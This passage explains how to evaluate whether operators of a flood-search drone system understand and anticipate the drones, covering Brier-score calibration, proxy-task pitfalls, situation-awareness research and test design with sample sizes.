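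Evaluators can time how quickly operators notice a deviation without asking them questions, but the average can mislead. Suppose three operators take 20, 30 and 40 seconds to notice that drone 3 has left its street, and a fourth never notices. The average of the recorded times is 30 seconds, which leaves out the fourth operator. A better measure is the share of operators who notice within five minutes, because in the flood search the drone left its street at 15:12 and the operator sent the boat away at 15:17.

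Designers ultimately care about mission performance, but measuring it reveals little about why a team succeeded. An operator who wrongly believes the search is complete does no harm by sending the boat elsewhere if Mill Street happens to be empty. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) concludes that mission outcomes alone will not reveal a team's vulnerabilities, and recommends also measuring what its members can do and how they interact. For the drones, testers could also count how often the operator's next order depended on a false belief, whether or not it caused harm.

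### Separating confidence from accuracy

If an operator predicts that drone 3 will go to Quay Street, it matters how sure the operator is. Someone who is 99% sure may send the only boat away, and someone who is 60% sure may wait. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, takes this into account:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the drone goes to Quay Street and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *q* and the operator states *p*, the expected score is

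*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so operators get the best score by stating what they really believe.

Suppose three operators each make ten predictions, and each is right eight times. Ana is 80% sure every time, and Ben is 99% sure every time. Cleo is 95% sure of six predictions, all of them right, and 50% sure of the other four, two of them right. Their average scores break down into three parts:

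average score = calibration error − discrimination + *r*(1 − *r*)

Here *r* is the share of all predictions that were right, in this case 0.8. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the operator's confidence and the share of predictions made with that confidence that were right. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and *r*, so it is high when the operator is more confident in the right predictions than in the wrong ones.

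| Operator | Calibration error | Discrimination | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Ben | 0.036 | 0 | 0.196 |
| Cleo | 0.002 | 0.060 | 0.102 |

All three are equally accurate, but Ben is overconfident. Ana's confidence is right on average but doesn't indicate which predictions will fail. Cleo knows when to hold the boat back. A display that helped Ana judge this as well as Cleo does would be valuable even if accuracy stayed at 80%. A real test would need many more than ten predictions, because with so few, one lucky guess changes these figures a lot.

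Rare events can make the score misleading. If drone 3 diverts in 5% of cases, an operator who always puts the chance of a diversion at 5% averages 0.0475. That looks better than Cleo's score, but it takes no skill at anticipating diversions. Designers should therefore compare operators' scores with the score from this simple forecast rather than with zero. They should also score cases with and without a diversion separately, since someone who predicted a diversion every time would be right about every diversion and wrong about every other case.

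### When good predictions don't lead to good decisions

A display that does well on a prediction task may still not improve decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared prediction with decision-making, using a simulated AI that judged whether the fat in a meal exceeded a certain percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time, and its explanations either showed similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

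In the first experiment, 183 people saw a meal, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation used similar meals or ingredients. When the explanation contained a mistake, they were right 40% of the time with similar meals and 41% with ingredients. A designer would have concluded from these results that the two kinds of explanation were equally good.

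In the second experiment, other people judged the meals themselves with the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, the 65 people who received explanations answered correctly 63% of the time when the explanation showed similar meals, but only 48% when it listed ingredients. Most of them still preferred the AI that listed ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people had to study the explanation to predict the AI, but could ignore it when making their own decision.

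The participants were online workers judging photographs of food, and the AI had no next action for them to predict. An operator's decisions often depend directly on what a drone will do, so success at prediction may carry over better to the actual task, as it seemed to in Fisac and colleagues' toy-robot experiment. The food study shows only that a prediction task can miss an important difference.

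Newer reviews cover situation awareness as a whole rather than prediction tasks. Bakdash et al. (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, which means that awareness accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance on average. The plausible range for individual results was wide, from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, describes the link as moderate. Even a moderate correlation is too weak for designers to assume that a display that improves awareness will also improve decisions, so they have to measure the decisions too.

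### A fair test

To find out whether projections and what-if answers help the operator of the flood search, the designers would need four versions of the system: one with neither feature, one with only projections, one with only what-if answers, and one with both. The drones, status display and training should be the same in all four. Each operator would use every version on missions of similar difficulty, with the order varied between operators. Testing each feature alone avoids the weakness of the 17 transparency experiments, which added information cumulatively.

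Adding predictable plans, answers about future actions and theory-of-mind models would make five mechanisms and 32 versions. Testing 16 well-chosen versions can still show the effect of each mechanism and each pair, provided that combinations of three or more add little. To test predictable plans, the designers would change how the drones choose their routes and leave the display unchanged.

Test operators should be people who supervise drones in real emergencies. Students are easier to recruit, but they have no work habits that a new display could disrupt, and they have never been accountable for losing a drone.

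The missions must include events that rarely happen. If a relay drone fails in one mission out of 50, 20 ordinary missions have a 67% chance of including no such failure. The designers should therefore stage link losses, diversions, broken sensors and two drones changing plan at once. They should also make some of the software's forecasts wrong, for example by adding wind that its model leaves out, to find out whether operators notice. The National Academies emphasize testing in conditions beyond the limits of what an AI system can handle. Most missions should still be uneventful, or the operators will learn to expect trouble every time.

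In each staged event, the designers would mainly measure what the operator decides, such as whether to send the boat away from an unfinished street. They would also record how long the operator takes to notice the event. They would ask for predictions in only half of the missions, to check whether the questions change what operators do. In the simulator, they can also save the mission whenever an operator asks a what-if question, then run both the chosen and the rejected plan from that point to score the forecasts for each.

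The designers should set the pass mark before the test begins. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of operators can predict what drone 3 will do after a link loss, they would need 29 operators who all answer correctly, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. If one operator answers incorrectly, they would need 46 in total. Asking three operators ten questions each would not give the same confidence, because one person's answers tend to be right or wrong together. If only 12 experienced operators are available and all 12 answer correctly, the designers can be 95% confident only that the true share is at least about 78%.

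A simulator can't include everything that goes wrong in the field. The National Academies describe an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. So the flood-search system also needs trials with real drones and radios in bad weather.

The National Academies also recommend testing with users before each software update, especially one that changes how the system behaves. An update that lets drone 3 search streets in a more efficient order could make an experienced operator's predictions worse. Before releasing it, the designers should ask operators who know the old version to predict what the new one will do, and explain the change wherever those predictions are wrong.
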